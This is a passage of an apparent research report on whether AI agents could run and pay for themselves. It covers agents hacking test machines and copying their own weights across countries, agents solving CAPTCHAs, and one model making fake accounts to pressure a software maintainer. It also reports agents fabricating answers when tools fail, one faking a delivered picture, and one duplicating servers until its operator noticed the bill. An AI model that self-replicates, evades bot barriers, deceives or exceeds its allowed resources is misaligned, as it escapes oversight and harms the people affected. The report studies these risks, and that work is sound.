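All three Claude models almost always got control of the target, so the rise from 6% to 81% came from the later steps: moving a very large file, starting the software that runs the model, and getting an answer from it. An agent that rents a machine legitimately starts with control and faces much the same later steps. Among runs that got control, Opus 4.6 finished the installation in 29 of 35, Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 28 and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 9 of 30. The smaller Qwen model did better than the one four times its size, so an agent choosing a model to run can't assume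 the bigger one is worth the extra rent.

Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so the Claude agents installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of copying themselves. If an agent on a hosted model did this to survive, only a different and much weaker model would survive. The Qwen agents did copy their own weights, and one run with Qwen3.6-27B went on to produce a chain of three copies on machines in three more countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help.

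The researchers supplied every computer, already fitted with a suitable GPU, so the study did not test whether an agent could pay for a machine. The agents needed no account, money or identity. The targets were deliberately vulnerable and had no defences, and the researchers told the agents which machine to attack, so the results are only weak evidence about breaking into ordinary computers. OpenAI's agents did break into a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, but they never had to find a computer of their own.

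Some published extrapolations from the study need heavy discounting. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a simulator in which Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of equally vulnerable targets with powerful GPUs, and Palisade Research calls the result an upper limit. At $1,007 a month each, renting machines for 13,000 copies would cost about $13 million a month.

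The 81% also has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, because it comes from only 36 runs. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. It produced a working copy in 33% of the rest, or 15% of all its runs.

Setting up a machine is **partly solved**, and close to largely solved for a standard installation. The best results are high success rates on single attempts, but in simplified settings. The 51.0% score on DeployBench, which is more realistic, came from a model that several stronger ones have since replaced. An agent that uses a hosted model has less to set up because it only needs to install the scaffold.

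### Keeping it running

A server that works at first can later run out of memory or disk space, or break after an update. Fu and colleagues tested how well agents deal with such faults by breaking realistic applications, including an online shop and a workplace chat service, in 20 ways. The agent had an hour to find and fix each fault. An automatic check then monitored the system under continuing traffic and tested whether the repair held after a restart or when the cause of the fault returned.

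The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at a high effort setting, passed 64.3% of the time. In 55% of all attempts with usable records, agents carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of those attempts passed. Some agents stopped before the system had recovered, or without clearing up the damage the fault had left. Others kept changing things after the fix and broke the system again. For eight of the models, going from the lowest effort setting to the highest raised the success rate only from 39.2% to 43.8% and multiplied the cost by 2.3.

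Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, found a similar pattern on 12 system-administration tasks, some of them on physical machines. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether a system worked after the repair, 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of the checks on whether the agent had cleaned up after itself. The checks come from different tasks, so the falling scores don't show the same repairs failing over time. The low cleanup score matters more to an agent that pays its own bills than to most, because a forgotten cloud server costs as much as one in use. Gao and colleagues haven't yet tested agents on commercial cloud services.

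Scores fall further when faults keep coming. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) injected about sixty faults in an hour, with around six active at any moment, and woke the agent every two minutes. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. An agent could earn up to two-thirds of the marks for grouping the alerts correctly and finding the causes, so the score isn't a success rate. The agents almost never finished a repair before the testers removed the fault. On SREGym, an older benchmark with one fault at a time, agents had fixed up to 78.5% of faults.

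All of these systems are much more complicated than one agent's own server. The chat system in Incident-Arena has 45 services, while an agent needs a scaffold, some storage and perhaps a model. Its server would also have far fewer than sixty faults an hour. In these respects, the benchmarks underestimate how well agents would look after themselves.

In another respect, these tests make the job look easier, because the agent runs on a part of the system that the testers haven't broken and its model runs elsewhere. If a self-sustaining agent's only server stops, the agent stops too and can't repair anything. Something outside the agent then has to restart it, such as the host's automatic restart or a second machine, which adds to the rent. An agent on a hosted model loses less when its server stops, because the model company keeps the model, the most demanding part, running.

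Keeping a machine running is **partly solved**, and agents are worse at it than at the other two jobs. The best agent fixes most single faults within an hour, but a failure can end its income. At 64.3% per fault, its chance of fixing three in a row is about 27%. An agent running a simple server would do better, but by how much depends on how it copes over weeks, which an hour-long test can't measure.

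## Identity checks, accounts and access to payment

An agent often has to pass an identity check to open an account with a host or collect money from a client. These checks range from a puzzle on a sign-up page to a bank's request for a passport. Improving the model helps with harder puzzles but doesn't let the agent get a passport.

### What a know-your-customer check asks for

US know-your-customer rules require a bank opening an account for a person to collect their name, date of birth, address and an identification number, such as a Social Security or passport number. The bank must then verify these details from documents or by comparing them with other records. Online providers often ask for a photo of an identity document and a live picture of the customer's face. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify the people who own or control it, so an agent can't avoid the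 check by trading through a company.

The main purpose of identity checks is to stop money laundering and the funding of terrorism. The American requirement comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress extended in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Britain has the Money Laundering Regulations of 2017. EU countries have national laws based on common directives, and a single EU regulation is due to apply from July 2027. Most other countries follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body.

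These laws mainly bind financial firms, but an agent can meet an identity check in other places too.

| Where | What it usually asks for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | A full identity check | Money-laundering law |
| Payment processors | The identity of the seller, and of the people behind a company | Money-laundering law and the terms of partner banks and card networks |
| Exchanges that hold customers' cryptocurrency | A full identity check | Money-laundering law in most large markets |
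| Freelance platforms | Name, address and tax number, and often an identity document | Tax reporting, fraud prevention and the terms of the firms that pay freelancers |
| Cloud providers | An email address, a phone number and a payment card, and sometimes more | Mostly their own fraud prevention |

The identity checks on freelance platforms matter most for an agent trying to earn money. Since 2023, EU tax rules have required platforms to collect and check the names, addresses and tax numbers of people who sell services through them. A cloud provider that asks only for a payment card also relies on an identity check, because banks normally check a customer's identity before issuing a card. An agent that buys tokens can also face a check by the model company. Since 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations for a government-issued identity document before giving them access to some of its most advanced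 models through its API.

### Phone codes, CAPTCHAs and bans on bots

Many sign-up pages have only weaker barriers. Phone verification shows that the customer can receive a code sent to a particular number, and a CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Neither establishes the customer's name. Some sites also ban automated accounts in their terms of use. An agent may break such a ban unnoticed for a while, but when the site finds out, it can close the account, and the agent loses its ratings and perhaps its unpaid earnings.

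*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on ten kinds of CAPTCHA in simulated web pages. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90.0% on plain pages and 79.2% on pages with distracting content. It solved 62.0% of the harder versions, which existed for five of the ten kinds.

For eight of the kinds, Song and colleagues also checked whether the agent's actions on the page matched its answer. Opus 4.6's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 45.0%. Commercial services also look at how a visitor behaves, so the 45.0% is a better guide to real sites than the 90.0%. It could still be too high, because the researchers did not try to reproduce a full commercial bot-detection system.

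Several stronger models have come out since that test. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents now solve conventional CAPTCHAs at high rates. Its benchmark, published in November, has 125 new puzzles that require spatial reasoning, and each model attempted three versions of every puzzle.

| | Share of all attempts solved | Share of puzzles solved in all three versions |
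|---|---|---|
| Humans | 94.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 57.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.5% | 22.4% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 32.0% | 7.2% |

GPT-6 Astra solved all three versions of 58.4% of the puzzles. If its chance of success were the same on every puzzle, that figure would be about 41% ($0.741^3$). Its failures are therefore concentrated on certain puzzles, and further attempts at those would help less than its 74.1% success rate suggests. The results don't include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better.

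CAPTCHA designers can respond with new kinds of puzzle, as this benchmark shows, but there is a limit to how hard they can make them. People already fail about 6% of these puzzles and take an average of 33 seconds on each, and harder puzzles will turn away more of a site's real customers.

Weak sign-up barriers have already failed to keep agents out. In a cyber test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July 2026, a model made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

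### Why a better model doesn't pass

CAPTCHAs test an ability, so models pass more of them as they improve. A know-your-customer check verifies that the customer is a person, or a firm with identifiable people behind it. An agent has no date of birth or passport, however capable it becomes.

AISI's RepliBench measured how well agents can deceive an identity check, and every model tested in spring 2025 failed. But a higher score on that test would mean that models had become better at fraud. An account that an agent gets by fraud is also an unreliable way to support itself, because banks keep monitoring accounts after opening them and can freeze the money.

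Qu and colleagues write that legal systems don't currently recognise AI software as an independent legal actor and usually hold its developers, deployers or operators liable. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. The law could in principle change, and the paper considers giving agents a limited legal personality, somewhat like a company's, so that a court could fine an agent or make it carry insurance. The aim would be to give courts a party with assets to pay compensation.

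The objection is that people could use such an agent to escape liability for harm they caused. Qu and colleagues therefore prefer rules that let authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds and that keep the people who enable or profit from the agent liable. Under either proposal, an agent would have duties of its own, but a bank would still have to decide whether to accept it as a customer.

For now, a person usually passes the check and lets the agent use the account, as people did for the six agents in *OpenLife*. An agent could cover all its costs from an account in someone else's name. But it would still depend on that person, who may be held responsible for what it does and can close the account at any time.

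### Working where nobody asks for a name

An agent may not need a bank account, because software can create the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet without anyone's permission. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a wallet at the protocol level. An agent paid in cryptocurrency could buy tokens and rent servers from companies that accept it. They conclude that control by banks, platforms and governments affects how common self-sovereign agents will be but can't prevent them entirely.

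That is probably right, but it doesn't show whether an agent can make a living this way, which is hard for two reasons.

An agent has less control over its money than over its wallet. Agents mostly pay in stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and keeps at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The most common one among agents is USDC, and its issuer, Circle, can block an address from moving it. Turning the tokens into ordinary money usually means using an exchange, which again requires an identity check.

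Income is the larger problem, because most clients on freelance platforms pay in ordinary money through the platform. An agent outside that system has to find customers who will pay a stranger in cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues note that most agents with their own wallets have depended on a single source of income, typically issuing "meme coins", tokens whose price depends on little besides attention. That income can end if one platform changes its policy or if demand for the tokens disappears.

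### Paying on a person's behalf

The other reply is that companies are building lawful ways for agents to pay. The most widely used is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. When an agent asks a website for something that costs money, such as data, the website's server replies with a price and a long-unused web status code, 402 ("Payment Required"). The agent sends the request again with a signed authorisation for that amount. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, records the payment on a blockchain and pays the transaction fee. The server then provides what the agent asked for.

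In most cases a developer puts money into the agent's wallet as an allowance, and nobody approves the individual payments. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracking firm TRM Labs, points out that this leaves no step at which a person could stop a suspicious payment. The payment record also doesn't show who is responsible for the agent. If a payment causes harm, the general rule applies, and a court would look for the developer or operator.

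#### How much agents use x402

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, another blockchain-tracking firm, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents. The foundation that looks after the protocol has 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

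The number of payments says little about real use, however. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments that moved $44.1 million on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They traced which wallets had funded which others, and sorted the payments by whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets:

| Type of payment | Share of payments |
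|---|---|
| A wallet paying itself, or money circulating in a closed group | 21.2% |
| Payments between wallets that appear linked | 63.8% |
| Payments to someone outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% |

Because facilitators pay the transaction fees, anyone can inflate the number of payments almost for free. Reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in fees, which the facilitators would pay. The closed loops alone accounted for 54% of the value, so at most $20.3 million of the total could be real trade. The researchers could trace only about $188,000 to a service they could identify. The true figure could be anywhere between those two amounts, but even $20.3 million is small for a market that is supposed to support an economy of agents.

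Real trade need not involve agents either, since an ordinary script can make x402 payments. Hodge started from $52.7 million of payments on three blockchains since May 2025 and removed those that didn't look like commerce, such as wallets paying themselves, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. The estimate treats a payer that always pays the same price as a script, so it may miss agents that use one service repeatedly. Hodge estimates that agents spent only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402 in 2026, enough to rent about five to eleven of the single-GPU machines that cost $1,007 a month.

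An agent could also earn money through x402 by selling data or a service to other programs without giving its name. Few sellers earn much. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 offers on Base in the main catalogue of x402 services, but only 811 distinct recipients behind them. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and half of those had earned $3.96 or less in total. At 10 cents a request, an agent would need about 10,000 paid requests a month to rent that single-GPU machine, while the median seller has had about 40 in its lifetime.

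Chainalysis found that about 90% of the active wallets it examined received another deposit within 30 days, compared with 71% a year earlier. Grigera Naón takes this as a sign that developers are using agents for ongoing work. The deposits could in principle be agents' earnings, but if most of them come from developers, the growth of x402 is evidence that agents can spend money but not that they can support themselves.

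#### Signed permission and "know your agent"

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides a way to show that a person agreed to a purchase, which x402 does not. The user signs a digital authorisation, either for a particular basket of goods or for a purchase within set limits that the agent can make later. The merchant and the payment company can check the signature before taking the money and use it as evidence if the user disputes the payment. The user remains the customer, and responsibility rests with someone whose identity a bank or card company has already checked.

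Two related schemes are ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, which lets a user buy from a merchant inside a conversation with an AI assistant, and MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, which lets programs pay for services such as computing. Hodge ranks x402 as the most widely adopted of the four. It is also the only one whose full volume is visible on public blockchains, so outsiders can't check AP2's use in the same way. The backing of large companies isn't evidence that many agents pay with AP2.

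"Know your agent" schemes aim to identify AI agents, much as know-your-customer checks identify people. The agent carries a signed credential that merchants can check. The credential identifies the agent and, in stricter versions, links it to a verified person or firm. Visa announced one such scheme, the Trusted Agent Protocol, in October 2025. People can also declare that they own an agent in public registries on blockchains, but Hodge reports that most participants in x402 don't use these registries and that nobody verifies the claims of those who do.

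These schemes could remove many of the obstacles for agents that work for someone. A merchant that now blocks all bots might let in one whose owner it can identify. But a scheme that ties an agent to a responsible person doesn't help an agent without one. If merchants come to expect a credential, such agents may even find it harder to buy things.

### What cloud providers have to ask

The United States has no general rule that cloud providers must identify their customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed one for foreign customers. It would have required American companies that rent out computing to verify those customers' identities, keep records and make their foreign resellers do the same. More than a year later the department had not finalized it.

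A rule with a different aim took effect on 19 November 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting round limits on chip exports by renting the chips in third countries (BIS, 2026).

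To comply, a data centre presumably has to identify its large customers and find out where their parent companies are based. The rule is about nationality and scale, not whether a customer is a person or a program, and an agent that rents one graphics card is probably far too small to be covered. Some operators may respond by asking all their customers more questions.

Other countries have gone further. India, for example, has since 2022 required data centres and cloud providers to record their customers' validated names, addresses and contact details and keep them for at least five years. The EU's anti-money-laundering rules cover financial firms, cryptocurrency services and some other businesses, but not cloud hosting as such.

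An agent's access to computers therefore depends a good deal on where the host is and what the host chooses to ask customers. Qu and colleagues suggest that governments could make it harder for agents to run without people, for example by watching for unusual patterns in automated renting or requiring human verification in sensitive settings. Both measures would inconvenience the many firms whose software rents servers automatically, which may explain why rules have so far focused on the customer's identity.

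### The grade: a bottleneck of permission

Identity checks are a **bottleneck** as of December 2026. An agent can't honestly pass a know-your-customer check by itself, so a person has to open the accounts that most paid work and ordinary money go through. The limit is permission rather than ability, since today's agents can competently use many of these accounts once a person has passed the check.

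Two related abilities, getting past CAPTCHAs and paying from a wallet, get a higher grade of **partly solved**. With CAPTCHAs, agents are still limited mostly by what they can do, though solving one doesn't give them permission to use a site that bans bots. Agents routinely pay from wallets, but people usually supply the money.

Identity checks matter more in some lines of business than in others. They keep an agent with no human behind it off Upwork, however good its work is. An agent that sells to other programs for cryptocurrency may never face an identity check, but it has to support itself in a market where the median seller has earned less than four dollars. A new model could improve the CAPTCHA scores within months, but the grade for identity will change only if banks and platforms accept agents as customers in their own right. Current law gives them no way to do that without a responsible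 person behind the account.

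## Recovering from errors over long runs

Even if a person passes the identity checks for an agent and the agent finds work, it then has to keep its affairs in order for weeks, during which some commands will fail and some decisions will turn out wrong. Most of the consequences don't show up in benchmarks, because testers start each run on a clean machine and discard it after scoring, so one run's mistakes can't affect the next. A self-sustaining agent starts each day with whatever it left behind the day before, including wrong notes and half-finished changes.

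To recover from an error during a long run, an agent has to notice it, find its cause, undo the damage and go back to what it was doing. Some agents in the server-repair tests managed the early steps but failed at a later one.

### Errors that announce themselves and errors that don't

A failed command is the easier kind of error, because the computer returns an error message. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) collected 2,100 runs from four models in a test environment with real files, databases and a small web server, and set up one of nine faults in each run. One fault locked a file, so the agent got a "permission denied" message when it tried to read it. The agents mostly noticed this error but didn't recover from it. They said they couldn't get the data or gave no answer in 78.1% of these runs, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in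 15.3%. Only 6.6% of the runs ended with the right answer, although every task had another route to it.

Another fault cut a result short without any error message. In one case the agent received only half the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. An agent that saves such a number to memory will keep planning from it, with no sign that anything is wrong.

Billing problems can also go unnoticed. An unpaid bill causes no errors until the host switches the machine off, and by then the agent can't respond. There doesn't seem to be a published case of an agent losing its server because it forgot to pay the host. The closest case is the agent on the DN42 job, which kept duplicating servers until its operator noticed the bill.

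An agent can also misjudge a finished job, as GPT-5.5 did when it delivered the faked bathroom picture. No program crashed, so nothing prompted the agent to check its work again.

### What a repair is worth

If a step succeeds with probability $p$, and the agent repairs a failed step with probability $r$, the effective success rate is

$$p + (1-p)\,r.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $r = 0.8$, the success rate with repair is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.98$. Repair cuts failures from one in ten to one in fifty, which is as good as switching to a model that fails a fifth as often.

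An agent can repair only the errors it notices. If it notices a failure with probability $d$ and fixes what it notices with probability $f$, it recovers with probability $r = d \times f$. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often agents notice failures. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, in 1,920 trials. In most trials, one tool call failed or returned a wrong value. An AI judge then read the agent's next message, without knowing whether there had been a fault, and recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Kraishan checked the judge against human labels.

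| What the tool returned | Agent reported a problem | Adjusted for false alarms ($d$) | Effective success if $p = 0.9$ and $f = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% | 88% | 97.9% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 44% | 93.9% |
| A normal result | 26.8% | | |

The last two columns are calculations from Kraishan's figures. Agents reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without a fault, so some of the 58.8% were probably correct by chance. The adjustment subtracts 26.8 points and divides by the remaining 73.2. It may overcorrect, because the environments sometimes produced real errors, such as login failures. On these figures, silent errors leave about three times as many failed steps as visible ones.

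The formula also makes the agent look better than it is by ignoring the tokens each repair uses and the chance that a repair breaks something that was working. It covers only one attempt at repair. Several independent attempts would do better, but an agent that has accepted a wrong value has no reason to check it again. When Kaynar and colleagues gave agents truncated or garbled data, the agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of the runs.

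### The time horizon and the constant failure rate

The best-known measure of how well agents handle longer tasks is METR's time horizon. METR gives agents tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate from that time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

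METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable until it added longer tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

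The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple interpretation in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* A long task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. If the risk is the same in every hour of the task, success falls off like radioactive decay. With a 50% horizon of $h$ hours, the chance of completing a task of $t$ hours is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

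Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. That curve adds a parameter $k$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

The failure rate is constant if $k$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1. Every model had a $k$ below 1, mostly around 0.6, while people had about 0.37. The next table applies both curves to an agent with a 40-hour horizon.

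| | Constant failure rate ($k = 1$) | Falling failure rate ($k = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing an 8-hour task | 87% | 77% |
| Chance of completing a 40-hour task | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of completing a 160-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| Longest task with a 99% chance | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

With a falling rate, agents look better on very long tasks but much worse on short tasks they have to get right every time. The 2-minute figure shouldn't be taken literally, because METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and, according to Ord, gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain", and METR doesn't publish them because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

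A failure rate that falls as runs go on also doesn't mean that the agent gets steadier as it works. If the tasks it can't do tend to go wrong early, the remaining runs are on tasks it is more likely to complete, so the failure rate falls even though the agent hasn't changed. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes its time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would have helped it only on the mixed third.

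The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

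These curves may be too pessimistic about whether agents can sustain themselves. They give the chance that an agent completes a whole task successfully, but an agent that pays a bill late or repairs its server a day late can carry on. The curves may also be too optimistic, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and testers check the results, while an agent on its own has to judge its work without them.

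### Consistency across repeated runs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. One, GAIA, has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing and file handling. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and they used the 26 tasks whose answers other researchers had verified. If a model succeeds on a share $\hat{p}$ of its five runs at a task, its consistency on that task is

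$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2.$$

An agent that succeeds on all five attempts at a task, or fails on all five, scores 1 for consistency. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, so agents that could solve a task often failed to do so again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A broader reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well an agent's confidence matches its results, rose only a little over 24 months of releases up to mid-2026. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

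Kraishan found the same unevenness when every tool worked. Two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

Inconsistency can help an agent recover, because a task it failed once may succeed on another try. But the agent has to know that it failed. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each task. In recent models, especially Claude, the stated confidence is noticeably closer to the real success rate. But an agent that says "80%" after every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated and still can't tell which tasks to redo. On GAIA, the models' ability to tell their successes from their failures hadn't noticeably improved, and it was worse in some of the newest models.

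### Recovery after injected faults

Rabanser and colleagues also made tools fail with a probability of 20%, with faults such as timeouts and login errors. Most models did nearly as well as without faults. This is good evidence that agents can cope with temporary, visible errors.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested silent faults, in which a tool returns a well-formed but wrong result such as a negative stock count, as well as visible ones, in which it returns an error. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that require a chain of simulated tools, such as looking up a share price, converting it to euros and sending an email. Some faults affect only the first call. Others are permanent, so the agent has to find another tool or stop gracefully. The table gives the share of tasks that two of the nine models completed.

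| Model | No fault | Visible, first call only | Visible, permanent | Silent, first call only | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

Mentioning possible tool failures in the prompt helped the warned models a great deal and did little harm when nothing was wrong, so a scaffold could always include the warning. But the testers who supplied the warning also chose the faults, so it may help less with faults nobody expected. When Kraishan added a line asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each result, the model noticed no more errors than before. Even with the warning, no model in ToolMaze completed more than 34.0% of the tasks with permanent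 silent faults.

Better models help less with error recovery than with other capabilities. Zhu and colleagues found that fault tolerance improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task success did. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) compared open-weight models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters in three scaffolds. Faults, most of them permanent, cut the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model did not keep a larger share of its score. This is weak evidence on its own because it covers only two models from one family. Kaynar and colleagues tested a wider range of models, and recovery ranged from 18.9% for a small Llama model to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4. So a better model can help, but DeepSeek-V4 still gave wrong or unsupported answers in 27.2% of its runs with truncated data.

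*AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent set-ups and also identified silent data faults, rather than crashes, as the main weakness. But Kraishan also found that wrong values didn't clearly reduce the share of runs that ended in the right state, while removing a tool cut it to 39.9%. This is probably because the fault changed only what the agent read and left the underlying records correct, and many later steps may not have used the wrong value. Silent errors can be harmless in a task of a few steps, but they have more chances to cause failures when an agent runs for weeks.

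### Checks that catch silent errors

Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that watches the agent and can send its final answer back for revision. An early version asked a stronger language model whether the answer looked fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones, so it was little better than guessing. The final version uses ordinary code where it can, checking whether the figures in the answer appear in the tools' output and recalculating totals from the retrieved data. A language model checks only the remaining cases, to see whether the agent has answered a different question from the one asked.

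With this monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. This took extra computation, since the monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, and made an average of 6.4 calls per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps.

Checking against the tools' output also misses some errors. The $32,000 total was a correct sum of the rows the agent had received, so recalculating it from those rows would give $32,000 again. Detecting the error takes a source outside the agent's own record, such as a count of how many rows the file should have. An agent that lives on its income can also check its bank balance, which won't match its notes if a client hasn't paid.

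### How long agents have worked alone

The longest runs claimed for current agents are reported by the companies that make them. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can run loosely defined engineering work for days, directing hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. It attributes the model's honesty on long runs to its habits of building controls and flagging results that don't reproduce. Anthropic doesn't say how often the model misses an error or how often a person steps in. Qu and colleagues mention an earlier Anthropic project in which agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, with little human guidance. Compilers suit long unattended work unusually well because test programs give a clear pass or fail result.

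In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* described agents that carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the agents and decide which results to pursue. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's November figure that agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

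These results are far below what benchmark horizons suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at an 80% success rate, the horizon implied by benchmarks is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of model capability. But benchmarks probably do overstate the horizon, because OpenAI's staff assign messier tasks than METR does, most of which have no automatic check.

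In the longest runs that resemble self-support, the twelve weeks of *OpenLife*, people repaired the agents' failures.

### The agent's opinion of its own work

The main unsolved problem in recovery is that agents are too optimistic about their own work, which is why the Center for AI Safety added a critic to its freelance tests. Many of the agents asked to get research software running also stopped too soon. An agent that thinks its work is finished won't try to fix it, so $r$ in the formula is zero, however good the model is at fixing errors.

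Models also showed weak judgment in METR's newer tests. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. However, they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

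Self-checking works better for some kinds of work than others. On GDPval's office tasks, the automated grader agreed with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. An agent that writes reports may therefore be able to judge them fairly well, unlike one that makes 3D models.

### Separate grades for visible and silent errors

Recovery from visible errors is **partly solved** as of December 2026. Agents notice about nine in ten of them and usually get past the temporary ones. They do much worse when a tool stays broken and they have to find another way.

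Recovery from silent errors is a **bottleneck**. Without a warning, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed fewer than one in ten of the ToolMaze tasks with silent faults. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may do considerably better, so this grade could change once they take the same test. The weakness matters less for an agent that sells code with automatic tests than for one that sells designs, whose errors can go unnoticed until the client refuses to pay.

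## Adapting to obstacles nobody planned for

An agent can get into trouble even when its work is sound and all its tools are running, because the world has changed or was never properly described to it. A freelance site may redesign its order form, a marketplace may ban the product the agent sells, or a supplier may start lying about prices. When the American government restricted access to Claude Fable 5, an agent running on that model would have had to find another one.

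Adaptation is hard to test because an obstacle that testers repeat soon stops being a surprise. The best controlled test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions.

### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation, which the researcher François Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It has 135 games: 25 public ones, 55 that the foundation uses to test companies' models, and 55 that it keeps for a competition. Each game uses a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. At each turn the player presses a key, clicks a cell or undoes the last move, and the grid updates.

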